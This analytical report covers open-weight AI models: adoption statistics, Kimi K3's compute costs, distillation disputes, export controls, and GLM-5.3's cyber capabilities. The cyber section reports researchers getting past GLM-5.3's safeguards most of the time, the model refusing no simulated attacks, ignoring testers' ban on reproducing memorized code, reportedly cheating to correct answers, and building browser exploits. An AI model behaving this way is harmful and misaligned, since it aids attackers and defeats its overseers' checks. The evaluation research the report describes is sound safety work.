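National differences suggest that having a domestic model has little to do with how many people use AI. In early 2026, the share of people using AI was 70.1 percent in the Emirates and 63.4 percent in Singapore, but only 31.3 percent in the United States, which builds the best models. South Africa reached 23.1 percent, according to IT-Online. Microsoft reports that Switzerland's share rose three points in a quarter to 37.8 percent, but the country's own model, Apertus, probably contributed little. Microsoft attributes the Emirates' lead to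 years of government use of AI and high public trust.

South Korea, where AI use has grown fastest, is evidence against crediting open weights. The share of people using AI there rose from 25.9 percent in the first half of 2025 to 37.1 percent in early 2026. Microsoft links much of this to improvements in Korean by OpenAI's closed models. On the national university entrance exam, GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100. Koreans barely use DeepSeek, whose weights are open. Government policy and a craze for AI-made cartoon portraits also helped, so the causes cannot be separated neatly. Still, people do seem to start using AI once it works in their own language. If so, SEA-LION and Sunflower address the right problem, and they do so in languages that OpenAI may be slow to support.

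Microsoft's method can also miss the effects of open weights. Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) explains that the estimates rest on records from more than a billion Windows devices, which Microsoft adjusts to account for other devices. The estimates depend more on this adjustment in countries where most people go online by phone. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that figures for Russia, Iran and parts of China are especially uncertain. The measure counts people who used an AI website or app, so it probably leaves out a Kenyan mother who gets an answer from an adapted Llama by text message, or a factory that runs Qwen on its own machines.

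Microsoft attributes the gap to electricity, internet connections and skills. In the Global South, 65.7 percent of people have internet access, compared with 90.1 percent in the North. Dividing each group's AI use by its internet access gives a rate among people online of 23 percent in the South and 31 percent in the North, which reduces the North-to-South ratio from 1.79 to 1.30. This calculation somewhat overstates the role of internet access, because Microsoft uses internet access to estimate AI use. But the result agrees with the World Bank's account, and it would mean that a better free model can close only a small part of the gap until more people are online.

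These figures count someone who tried a chatbot once the same as a programmer who runs AI agents all day. If AI follows the older technologies that Comin and Mestieri studied, the ratio between rich and poor countries on Microsoft's measure could fall to 1 while the gap in what they get out of AI kept growing.

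## Kimi K3 and the computing power needed to train and run it

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and published its weights eleven days later. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports that the model has 2.8 trillion weights and uses 104 billion of them for each token. No developer had published a larger model. Kimi K3 needs at least eight of the largest graphics cards on the market, while Sunbird's smaller Ugandan model fits on one.

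K3 came close to the best American models of the time. In Moonshot's comparison on nine coding tests, Anthropic's Fable 5 came first on five, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on two and K3 on two. One of K3's wins is doubtful, because 35 percent of that test's tasks triggered a "fallback" in Fable, apparently to a weaker model. Artificial Analysis ranked K3 fourth in the world on its general index, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. Anyone able to run K3 that July therefore had a model about three months behind the frontier and paid only for the hardware.

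### How many chips K3 needs

A chip runs a model quickly only if the weights are in its own fast memory, so the size of the files sets a minimum number of chips. Most developers use one or two bytes for each weight. Moonshot stores most of K3's weights in MXFP4, a format that uses four bits, or half a byte:

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes

Nvidia's H100, for years the standard chip for AI, has 80 gigabytes of memory. The weights alone take up 1,400 gigabytes, so holding them would need 18 H100s.

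The real files are larger, at 1.56 terabytes according to a user's deployment report on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page, which raises the minimum to 20 chips. Part of the difference comes from the format. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so MXFP4 adds an eight-bit number for every group of 32 weights, which scales them all up or down together. That makes 4.25 bits per weight on average, or 1.49 terabytes in total. Moonshot also left some parts of the model uncompressed, including the attention blocks and the image-processing part, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*. Storing about 50 billion weights, less than 2 percent of the model, at two bytes each would account for the rest.

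Rounding weights to four bits usually makes a model a little worse. Moonshot limited this loss by rounding the weights during the later stages of training, so that the model adjusted to it.

The chips also need memory for the text they are processing. SGLang's developers, who make a program for running large models, cite an estimate of about 27 kilobytes per token on every chip. A conversation of a million tokens, the longest K3 can handle, would take 27 gigabytes on each chip. It would take 105 gigabytes if all 93 layers stored keys and values for every token, but only 24 do, and the other 69 keep a fixed-size summary. Even so, three machines with eight H100s each would have only about 15 gigabytes per chip left after loading the weights, too little for one conversation of that length.

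Companies normally buy or rent these chips in machines of eight, which raises the practical minimum further. The H200 figure below comes from the Hugging Face user. The B200 and B300 figures come from *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the developers of vLLM, another program for running models. The H100 figure is the next multiple of eight.

| Nvidia chip | Memory per chip | Chips needed to hold the weights | Practical minimum |
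|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 20 | 24 |
| H200 | 141 GB | 12 | 16 |
| B200 | 180 GB | 9 | 16 |
| B300 | 288 GB | 6 | 8 |

Older chips are also much slower. With a single request, the user's sixteen H200s produced 16.8 tokens a second, while vLLM's developers got 118 from sixteen of Nvidia's newer GB300s. The H200 cannot calculate directly in MXFP4, so it has to convert the weights as it runs. vLLM's developers raised the GB300 speed to 370 tokens a second by adding a small second model that predicts several tokens ahead, which K3 checks in one pass.

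### What a company, a university and a state can afford

A B300 cost $7.19 an hour to rent in late November 2026, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). At that price, eight would cost about $1,380 a day, or $504,000 a year. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for a proper service, and 64 would cost about $4 million a year.

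A company the size of Airbnb can easily pay that, but it may have no reason to. Moonshot charges $15 per million tokens of output, so $504,000 would buy 33.6 billion tokens from its service, or 92 million a day for a year. A company that needs fewer would save money by paying Moonshot, though it might still run the model itself to keep its data on its own machines. The Hugging Face user's two machines produced up to 147 tokens a second, or 12.7 million a day, which would cost $190 at Moonshot's price. Their sixteen chips would cost $768 a day even at $2 an hour each. This comparison somewhat favors Moonshot, because it leaves out the charge for input and the user had not yet pushed the machines to their limit.

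A university department can afford to rent eight B300s for a few days to test K3 or study how it works, but seldom for a year. Almost no department can retrain all of K3's weights. A common training method needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight, because it also stores the planned change to each weight and a running record of earlier changes. For K3 that is 44.8 terabytes, the memory of 560 H100s. LoRA, the method that the Chinese LLaMA developers used, avoids most of the extra memory by training only a small correction, but the department still needs enough chips to hold the original weights.

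Most governments could afford $4 million a year, but serving many people costs more. The user's two machines handled 54 requests at once. If a government gave K3 to 100,000 civil servants, and 1 percent of them were waiting for an answer at any moment, it would need 19 such pairs of machines, or 304 H200s. A rich country can buy that many if the United States allows the sale, but a poor one would do better to adapt a small model, as Sunbird did.

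Running the model takes skilled engineers as well as money. The Hugging Face user first tried vLLM, which filled 130 gigabytes of each H200's memory instead of the expected 98 and left no useful room for text. After testing other ways of dividing the model, the user concluded that vLLM was copying a large part of it onto every chip, and switched to SGLang, which needed two more fixes. Someone without that experience would not have got the model working on the sixteen chips.

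### Why Moonshot stopped taking subscribers

Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3 because demand had exceeded what its chips could handle, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

To generate each new token, the chips must read billions of weights from memory. They can use the same read for several customers at once, so serving 54 requests together is far more efficient than serving them in turn. On the user's H200s, going from one request to 54 raised total output about ninefold, but it also raised the typical waiting time from 28 seconds to a minute. Once the chips reach their limit, a company has to add more or turn customers away. K3 also always reasons in writing before it answers, so even a short reply can use many tokens.

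Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, told Scientific American that limited computing power makes publishing weights more attractive to Chinese companies. Other companies can then serve the model on their own chips, which spreads it much further than Moonshot could alone. Google Cloud offered K3 as soon as the weights came out, with instructions for running it on sixteen Nvidia chips. Moonshot gives up some sales, but it could not have served all those customers itself.

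Moonshot also gets help with its software. It published the program that runs K3's 69 fixed-memory layers, and an independent programmer made the program faster on the H100. Within a day, vLLM's developers had tested the improvement and built it into their own version. Mladenovic and colleagues assume in their model that a publisher receives this kind of community benefit.

A very large open model is most useful where there are many advanced chips, and the United States has far more of them than China. American cloud companies could offer K3 to new customers while Moonshot was turning them away. A release like this may therefore widen the American lead in deployment, even though the model is Chinese.

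### The gap in computing budgets

Training a model like K3 takes much more computing power than running it, and Chinese laboratories have much less computing power than their American rivals. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026) estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. OpenAI spent even more. The gap also exists between big companies. Alibaba plans to spend more than $53 billion on AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft made about $80 billion in AI-related capital investments in 2025, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*.

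DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also thinks China trails the US mainly because it lacks computing power, not talent (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*). He estimates that China is six to 18 months behind, a wider range than the three to six months in DeepSeek's own report on V4. Zegart and Johnston's findings about where DeepSeek's researchers trained support his view that China doesn't lack talent.

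Epoch AI considers three ways in which a laboratory with a tenth of a rival's computing power might keep up. It can invent better methods, copy the rival's, or train on the rival's outputs. All three let it get more from each chip. But they help it catch up only if they help it more than they help the rival:

effective gap = gap in computing power × (leader's efficiency gain ÷ follower's efficiency gain)

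If the leader has ten times as much computing power as the follower, a new method that doubles what both can do with each chip leaves the gap at tenfold. A method that triples what the follower can do with each chip but raises what the leader can do by only 50% narrows the gap to fivefold. The gap narrows only if the follower's efficiency grows by a larger factor than the leader's, and the catch-up equation leads to a similar condition.

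### Inventing and copying

A laboratory that is short of chips has a strong reason to find more efficient methods. DeepSeek developed its memory-saving attention and GRPO under that constraint. Moonshot says K3's design gets about 2.5 times as much out of its training compute as Kimi K2's did. A laboratory that does very large training runs may also avoid risky ideas, because it loses more when a run fails.

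Epoch AI nevertheless thinks that inventing new methods favours the leaders, if anyone. Laboratories use most of their computing power for experiments, so one with more chips can test more ideas. Some inventions, such as the transformer, also save a larger share of computing power in larger training runs. The leaders can also hire more of the best people. OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for lower prices in China. OpenAI and Google developed modern language models, the rules for scaling them up, and reasoning models.

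Publishing an invention also lets the leading developers use it. Moonshot's 2.5-fold gain therefore narrows the gap with OpenAI only until OpenAI adopts the methods, unless OpenAI already has something better and gains nothing from them.

Copying an AI advance is cheaper than inventing it and can be quick. Sometimes developers can reproduce an advance knowing only that it is possible. In 2021 a small academic team came fairly close to matching AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and before its design was public. Several laboratories built reasoning models within months of the release of OpenAI's o1.

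Moonshot drew heavily on open publications when it designed K3. The model compresses each token's data to half its width before its experts process it, which reduces the computation needed. vLLM's developers credit this technique to Nvidia, an American company. Raschka reports in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that in the updated K3.1 Pro, Moonshot replaced the attention mechanism in 24 layers with DeepSeek's method of selecting the most relevant positions. In both cases Moonshot learned from a developer that publishes its models, but it still had to train trillions of weights of its own.

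Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power. A follower that learned a new method the day it was released might still need three months to train a model with it, while the leader moved on. MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests they cannot find the answers they need in other people's work. Leaders also copy, most easily from rivals that publish their models.

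### Distilling

Distillation is different because it mostly helps the weaker model. Epoch AI guesses that it makes a tenfold gap several times smaller but doesn't close it.

The evidence on how much distillation helps is patchy. DeepSeek trained small Qwen models on R1's answers. Without distillation, matching their scores would have taken several times as much training compute on GPQA, a science test, and hundreds of times as much or more on a mathematics test. Such different results suggest that the gain depends heavily on the subject. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 matched or beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only one of its methods, so it reduced the data needed by at most a factor of six. OpenAI probably distilled GPT-5 mini from the much larger GPT-5, and people comparing the two models' answers preferred GPT-5's only about 56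 percent of the time.

DeepSeek's paper describes ordinary training of its small models on R1's written answers, whereas Epoch AI says in a note to its article that they learned from the probabilities R1 gave every possible token. Customers of a closed model also get written answers, so DeepSeek's small models are better evidence about distilling Claude or GPT than Epoch AI implies.

Distillation also has limits. A much smaller model cannot store all the knowledge in a large one. Distilled models tend to do better on familiar tests than on other work, and they still need reinforcement learning, which takes additional computing power. The owner of a closed model can also withhold its best version from customers. In April, Epoch AI thought the gap between Chinese and American models was unlikely to narrow much over the following two or three years.

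### Huawei's chips

China could escape much of this problem by making enough good chips itself, but it is still far from doing so. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips need more electricity for the same work. Two sites are not enough to establish the ratio between the two countries' total computing capacity, though the figure is in line with the spending gap.

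Huawei's chips are already useful for running models. DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 was handling a substantial share of the live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, TechNode reported. Training is harder because thousands of chips must exchange results constantly for weeks, and one slow or faulty chip can hold up the rest. Liang told investors that he expected Huawei to begin delivering training chips as early as the last quarter of 2026, according to two people cited in The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. Z.ai has switched on part of a data centre that uses Chinese chips. Until such projects grow much larger, Chinese laboratories will need foreign hardware for their biggest training runs.

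### The dispute over distillation

In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported. The same month, Anthropic linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation campaigns by Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* that Anthropic attributed more than 23 million of these exchanges to Moonshot, and that OpenAI said users connected with Moonshot had tried to extract its models' hidden reasoning.

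If each exchange contained about 10,000 tokens, the figure Epoch AI uses for a similar case, Moonshot's 23 million exchanges would contain 230 billion tokens. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens to pass R1's reasoning on to its small models, so that would be more than enough to matter. But Anthropic competes with these companies, and a count of exchanges does not show which ones Moonshot used for training.

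In talks that July, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. American companies do routinely use it to make small versions of their own models. The complaint is about permission, because OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competitors. One American official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

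OpenAI and Anthropic have since become better at detecting and blocking such customers. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that this had slowed the company's work, and that it had begun distilling models from Google and Meta instead.

### The rule on rented chips

Export controls had restricted the sale of advanced chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent them in other countries. Moonshot relied heavily on such rentals. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive for K3's development.

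A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this route. According to Cornelißen, anyone supplying American chips to a data centre outside the United States needs an export licence if the centre provides companies from China and other embargoed countries with more computing power than about 750 H100 or 330 B200 chips.

That limit would hardly stop anyone from running K3. The weights fit on 20 H100s, so 750 could hold 37 copies. Training is another matter. Moonshot would have needed about this many operations if it had trained K3 on as many tokens as DeepSeek used for V3:

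6 × 104 billion × 14.8 trillion = 9.2 × 10²⁴ operations

An H100 in a well-run training job performs about 400 trillion useful operations a second, so 750 of them would take nearly a year to complete the training run. Moonshot probably used more tokens than this estimate assumes, and it would also have needed chips for experiments. A company could try to rent smaller numbers of chips in several countries, but chips in distant data centres exchange results too slowly for most training.

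Moonshot recently cancelled a $150 million deal for access to Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre. The chips were from the Blackwell family, which includes the B200 and B300. At late-November prices, $150 million would rent about 2,400 B300s for a year, many times the new limit. According to Constantin, Moonshot is now looking for capacity in Europe, where the same rule applies, and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.

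### The reported delays

Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion weights, in November 2026, but two people told Reuters that it missed that date. One of them partly blamed the safeguards against distillation. The company then hoped to finish the model by the end of the year, but the same person said the new rule could delay the release until early 2027 or later. In the meantime, Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November.

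Moonshot has usually released its main models about six months apart. People familiar with the company expect a gap of a year or more if it loses all the computing power it rents abroad, which would put Kimi K4 in mid-2027. Researchers at DeepSeek reportedly estimated in October that their lag of three to six months could grow to nine if distillation became impossible.

The formula for the effect of a release can also be applied to distillation. In DeepSeek's estimate, the lag is nine months without distillation and three to six months with it, so distillation shortens DeepSeek's lag by three to six months. By comparison, Meta's leaked LLaMA weights saved an experienced Chinese laboratory at most three and a half months in 2023, and Meta's later releases saved almost no time.

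These reports are much weaker evidence than they appear, because The Business Times, Constantin and Cornelißen all rely wholly or partly on one Reuters story with anonymous sources. People inside a Chinese laboratory may prefer to blame Washington for a delay that has ordinary causes, since very large models are often late. They may also want to persuade investors or the Chinese government to pay for more chips. American officials have an interest in stories that their controls are working.

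GLM-5.5 was due in November, and the rule applied only from the 19th, so the rule can explain little of the delay so far. If American action caused the delay, the blocks on distillation are the more likely reason. The delay to Kimi K4 is only a forecast, and it assumes that Moonshot loses every foreign chip. The blocks were already in place when Moonshot published K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days behind the best closed model, but Moonshot may have collected the data it needed before the blocks began.

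The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* treats the two restrictions together as a serious threat, which they could become. K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December 2026. If Moonshot published nothing better until 1 July 2027 and American companies kept improving, its lag would reach 303 days. China's lag would grow that much only if DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba also released nothing better.

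### If rivals mainly used other routes

Access to closed models' answers and to rented chips changed during the autumn of 2026, and people inside Chinese laboratories described both changes as harmful. American companies withdrew no important open-weight models in that period, and Meta had just released some. If the people inside the laboratories are right, the leading Chinese laboratories had been relying much more on closed models' answers and rented chips than on American weights. Withholding open models as good as the ones American companies now publish would then do little to slow those laboratories.

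American open weights could still matter. Moonshot's move to Google's and Meta's models shows that it looks for another model to distill when one becomes unavailable. Google and Meta both publish the weights of some of their models, but the reports do not mention whether Moonshot used those or the companies' closed services. Nobody could stop Moonshot from distilling a model it had downloaded. The better Anthropic and OpenAI protect their closed models, the more useful a strong American open model would be to Moonshot.

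Moonshot would have to provide the computing power to run a downloaded model, however, whereas distilling Claude through Anthropic's service uses Anthropic's chips. At the speed the Hugging Face user measured, producing 230 billion tokens from a model as large as K3 would occupy about 800 H200s for a year. That estimate is probably several times too high, because a well-tuned system is faster and the customer writes some of the tokens in each exchange. But the chips would still come out of the supply that Moonshot needs for training. If Anthropic published the weights of a model as good as Fable 5, Moonshot would regain most of what the blocks had taken away, but its shortage of chips would limit how fast it could use the model.

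## GLM-5.3 and what a model a few months behind is worth

For some jobs, a model a few months behind the best one is almost as useful. A bank that translates letters needs a model that translates well, so it loses little if a better one exists. But it may lose a great deal if it defends its network with a weaker model than its attackers have. Cybersecurity includes jobs of both kinds, and governments and companies repeatedly tested open-weight models on it in 2026.

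### What Z.ai released

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks while selected security firms tested the model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported the company's warning that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that after the delay Z.ai released the weights under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use.

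GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June. In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, the company attributes every improvement to post-training and says that cyber ability grew faster than it expected. It reports that the new model more than doubles the old one's results at building exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw in other software. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reported that Japan's AI Safety Institute also measured more than a doubling.

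If Z.ai's account is right, a laboratory with enough chips and skill could have tried to get similar results by training GLM-5.2 further. The Chinese government could presumably have obtained GLM-5.3 from Z.ai without a public release. The release therefore mattered most to those who had neither option, including criminals, states without a strong laboratory, and small teams that defend software.

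According to the journalists Baptista and Chen, Z.ai argued that advanced tools should be available to open-source developers and small security teams, not controlled by a few closed companies. It also said it had trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and had added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. But those systems run alongside the model, so anyone who downloads the weights can leave them out.

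GLM-5.3's trained refusals come with its weights, but they are weak. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get round the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. The same techniques all failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and gains if buyers think open models are dangerous. However, Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the security company Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 refused none of the attacks it was asked to simulate.

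### How far behind it is

Barry put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind on cyber security, using a version of Epoch AI's index built from security tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores behind that estimate:

| Model | Released in 2026 | Cyber score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March | 157 |
| GLM-5.3 | August | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 | April | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 165 |
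| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | By October | 171 |

Closed models passed 160 in April, so GLM-5.3 was only four to five months behind when its weights came out at the end of August. By mid-October the lag had grown to six or seven months because time had passed. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

GLM-5.3 is best compared with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic describes as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release and gave it only to trusted defenders. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 comes close to it in exploit tests (Abdullahi, *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, 2026). GLM-5.3 trails by five points on Epoch AI's index, nearly as much as the leaders gained between April and October, so "nears" is a generous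 description of its overall cyber ability. The more important finding is that GLM-5.3 can also build complete exploits alone.

Irregular's results suggest a longer lag. GLM-5.3 completed three of thirteen simulated attacks with many dependent stages at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. The first closed model in which Irregular saw this kind of progress was GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, about eight months before GLM-5.3.

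In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Memorized code played a part in about 80 percent of the successful runs that Irregular examined, and the model repeatedly reproduced such code even when the testers forbade it. Memorization makes a planted flaw easier to spot because the model may be able to recall the original code. It would help less with a flaw that was already in the original, so scores on such tests probably overstate how well the model finds undiscovered flaws. Irregular had seen the same problem in closed models.

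Open models also tend to lag further behind on longer tasks. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that GLM-5.2 roughly matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks, a lag of four months. On attacks across a simulated network, it matched only the older Opus 4.5, a lag of seven months. CAISI also rated GLM-5.2's cyber ability as level with Opus 4.6's. UK AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months for earlier open models.

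### Half an attack and no attack

The joint British and American tests of Kimi K3 in July 2026 show how much the result can depend on what the testers count. For the first test, UK AISI and CAISI used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. It gives credit for each stage completed toward a full exploit. K3 scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2. But K3 never reached the last stage, where an attacker can run any code on the target. The best models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

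The second test was an attack on a simulated company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 finished the attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two best closed models had finished it in six and seven.

K3 therefore got 60 percent as far as the American models on the network, but it built none of the complete exploits that they could. A partial exploit is of little use to an attacker who needs a working one. A follower can keep scoring zero on complete exploits while its average score rises, then gain the ability with a single release. This may have happened with open-weight models that summer. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 three weeks after the K3 results came out, and in September CAISI found it to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to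 Fasano and colleagues.

UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the most the models could do. With safeguards on, those models would give an ordinary customer much less help with an attack, while K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying. The gap between what an attacker can get from an American model and from K3 is therefore smaller than the gap in their scores. The simulated network was also easier to attack than a real one, because nobody was defending it, the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers had made sure that a route to the end existed.

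### Attacks on flaws that developers have already fixed

Developers often publish the corrected code for a flaw days or weeks before the update reaches all users. During this interval, which security researchers call the patch gap, an attacker can use the correction to work out the flaw. This used to take an expert a long time. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested whether GLM-5.3 could do it for Firefox, a browser with more than 200 million users.

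In an isolated test environment, the model built working exploits for six recent releases of Firefox, at about $1,000 each and without human help. The exploits could have taken files from the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. The researchers could not repeat the result with Chrome, but Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, think a stronger model or better instructions might succeed. They add that phones and routers also have patch gaps.

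Mythos Preview had already done similar work. In Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, it built eight working exploits from 18 Firefox fixes, and eight more from 21 fixes to the core of Windows. Anthropic counted fixes and Epoch AI counted releases of the browser, so we cannot tell from the two studies how much better Mythos Preview is. Anthropic's Firefox exploits were also more serious, since they let an attacker run code.

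An attacker who exploits the patch gap is mainly racing the developer's update. Suppose an update takes 14 days to reach users after the fix is public, and the best model needs one day to build an exploit while a trailing model needs three. An attacker with the best model then has 13 days to attack, and one with the trailing model has 11, which is 85 percent as long. If the developer cuts the interval to two days, the trailing model finishes its exploit too late, while the best model still leaves a day to attack. The trailing model's disadvantage is therefore small when updates are slow and grows as they get faster.

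### More people gain an ability while the leader moves on

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown explained in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) why an ability can spread without the leader losing its lead. Chips get cheaper for the same performance, and better methods let developers train an equally good model with less computation. More developers can then afford to reach a given level of ability, which the paper calls the access effect. Every developer, including the leader, can also build a better model with the same budget, which the paper calls the performance effect.

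Suppose the cost of training a model to a given level halves every year. In six years, a university with $1 million will be able to train a model that costs $64 million today. But by then, the company that spent $64 million can spend the same amount on a model that would cost about $4 billion with today's chips and methods. The university will have gained an ability but will still be far behind the company.

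Publishing weights makes the access effect happen much faster. The university does not have to wait six years, because from the day of the release it pays only to run the model. Running costs fall too. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a 2025 finding that models small enough for a home computer's graphics card match the frontier within a year or less. Cyber security scores fit both effects, since open-weight models reached 160 in August and the leaders had moved from 165 to 171 by October.

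Pilz, Heim and Brown point out that the developers with the most computing power will usually discover a dangerous ability first, which leaves time for defence before others have it. Anthropic tried this with Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview. The defenders had four to five months before Z.ai published GLM-5.3, and they found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues.

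Finding a flaw helps a defender only if somebody fixes it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) cites a critical review by the security company VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public list and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Some of these may have been fixed without anyone updating the list. Even so, a shortage of people to make repairs seems to have limited the value of the head start more than the quality of the model did. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports UK AISI's warning that shorter lags give defenders less time to prepare.

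### Which jobs need the best model

UK AISI and CAISI measure cyber ability on a scale where an extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. Odds are the number of successes for each failure, so a success rate of 20 percent means odds of 0.25. A lead of 300 points multiplies the odds by 5.6, and one of 600 points multiplies them by 32.

| Type of task | Trailing model's success rate | With a 300-point lead | With a 600-point lead |
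|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 99% | 99.8% |
| Hard | 20% | 58% | 89% |
| Very hard | 1% | 5% | 24% |

On easy tasks, a model that is good enough is worth nearly as much as the best one, because there is little left to improve. Airbnb's summaries of support calls are probably like this, as are most translation and message sorting. A user who gets such a model six months late loses six months of use, but little after that.

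A small difference in reliability can grow when a job has many steps. If a job requires 20 correct steps in a row, a model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time has a 36 percent chance of finishing, while one that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has about an 82 percent chance. This may partly explain why GLM-5.2 was further behind on the simulated network than on short tasks. A company can therefore safely use a trailing model for single steps that a person checks, but may want the best model for long unsupervised work.

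In other jobs, the user's success depends on what a competitor has. If defenders have already searched a program with a better model and fixed what it found, an attacker with a weaker model will find few of the flaws that remain, even though that model may be excellent by last year's standards. The same model is much more dangerous to an old router or a hospital's neglected server, which nobody has searched for flaws. Where defenders are active, an attacker's success therefore depends on how its model compares with theirs. Elsewhere, it depends on whether the model is good enough to find the flaws at all.

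The security researcher Joshua Saxe thinks the neglected targets matter more. He argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that criminals and state hackers are seldom held back by one difficult task, and would gain from modest help with all of their work. They can also run an open-weight model privately, so no company can monitor them or close their account. Saxe wrote this about GLM-5.2, before Z.ai released a model that was twice as good at building exploits. If he is right, restricting Mythos Preview protected well-defended organisations for some months but did little for the rest.

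Open models also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says in the article that a system which stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic also quoted there, replies that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week but a hospital cannot. Commey's formula includes this delay between getting a model and using it well. The delay favours Hugging Face, which has many AI engineers, over a hospital, and probably rich countries over poor ones.

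It is too early to say how much harm trailing models have done. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes an autumn with so many serious disclosures that people called it "Black October", and thinks this was when AI's cyber risks started to materialise. He also thinks the heavy workload of emergency response teams may be a sign that the system is working. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports that VulnCheck had recorded more than 100,000 flaws by mid-November, and that the share exploited by attackers had stayed at about 1.4 percent. Since the total doubled, the number exploited roughly doubled too. Neither source establishes whether the attackers used open-weight models, closed ones or none.

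### What a lead is worth when progress speeds up

A lead in AI also matters because laboratories use their best models to build the next ones. In November 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR had access to Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thinks most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

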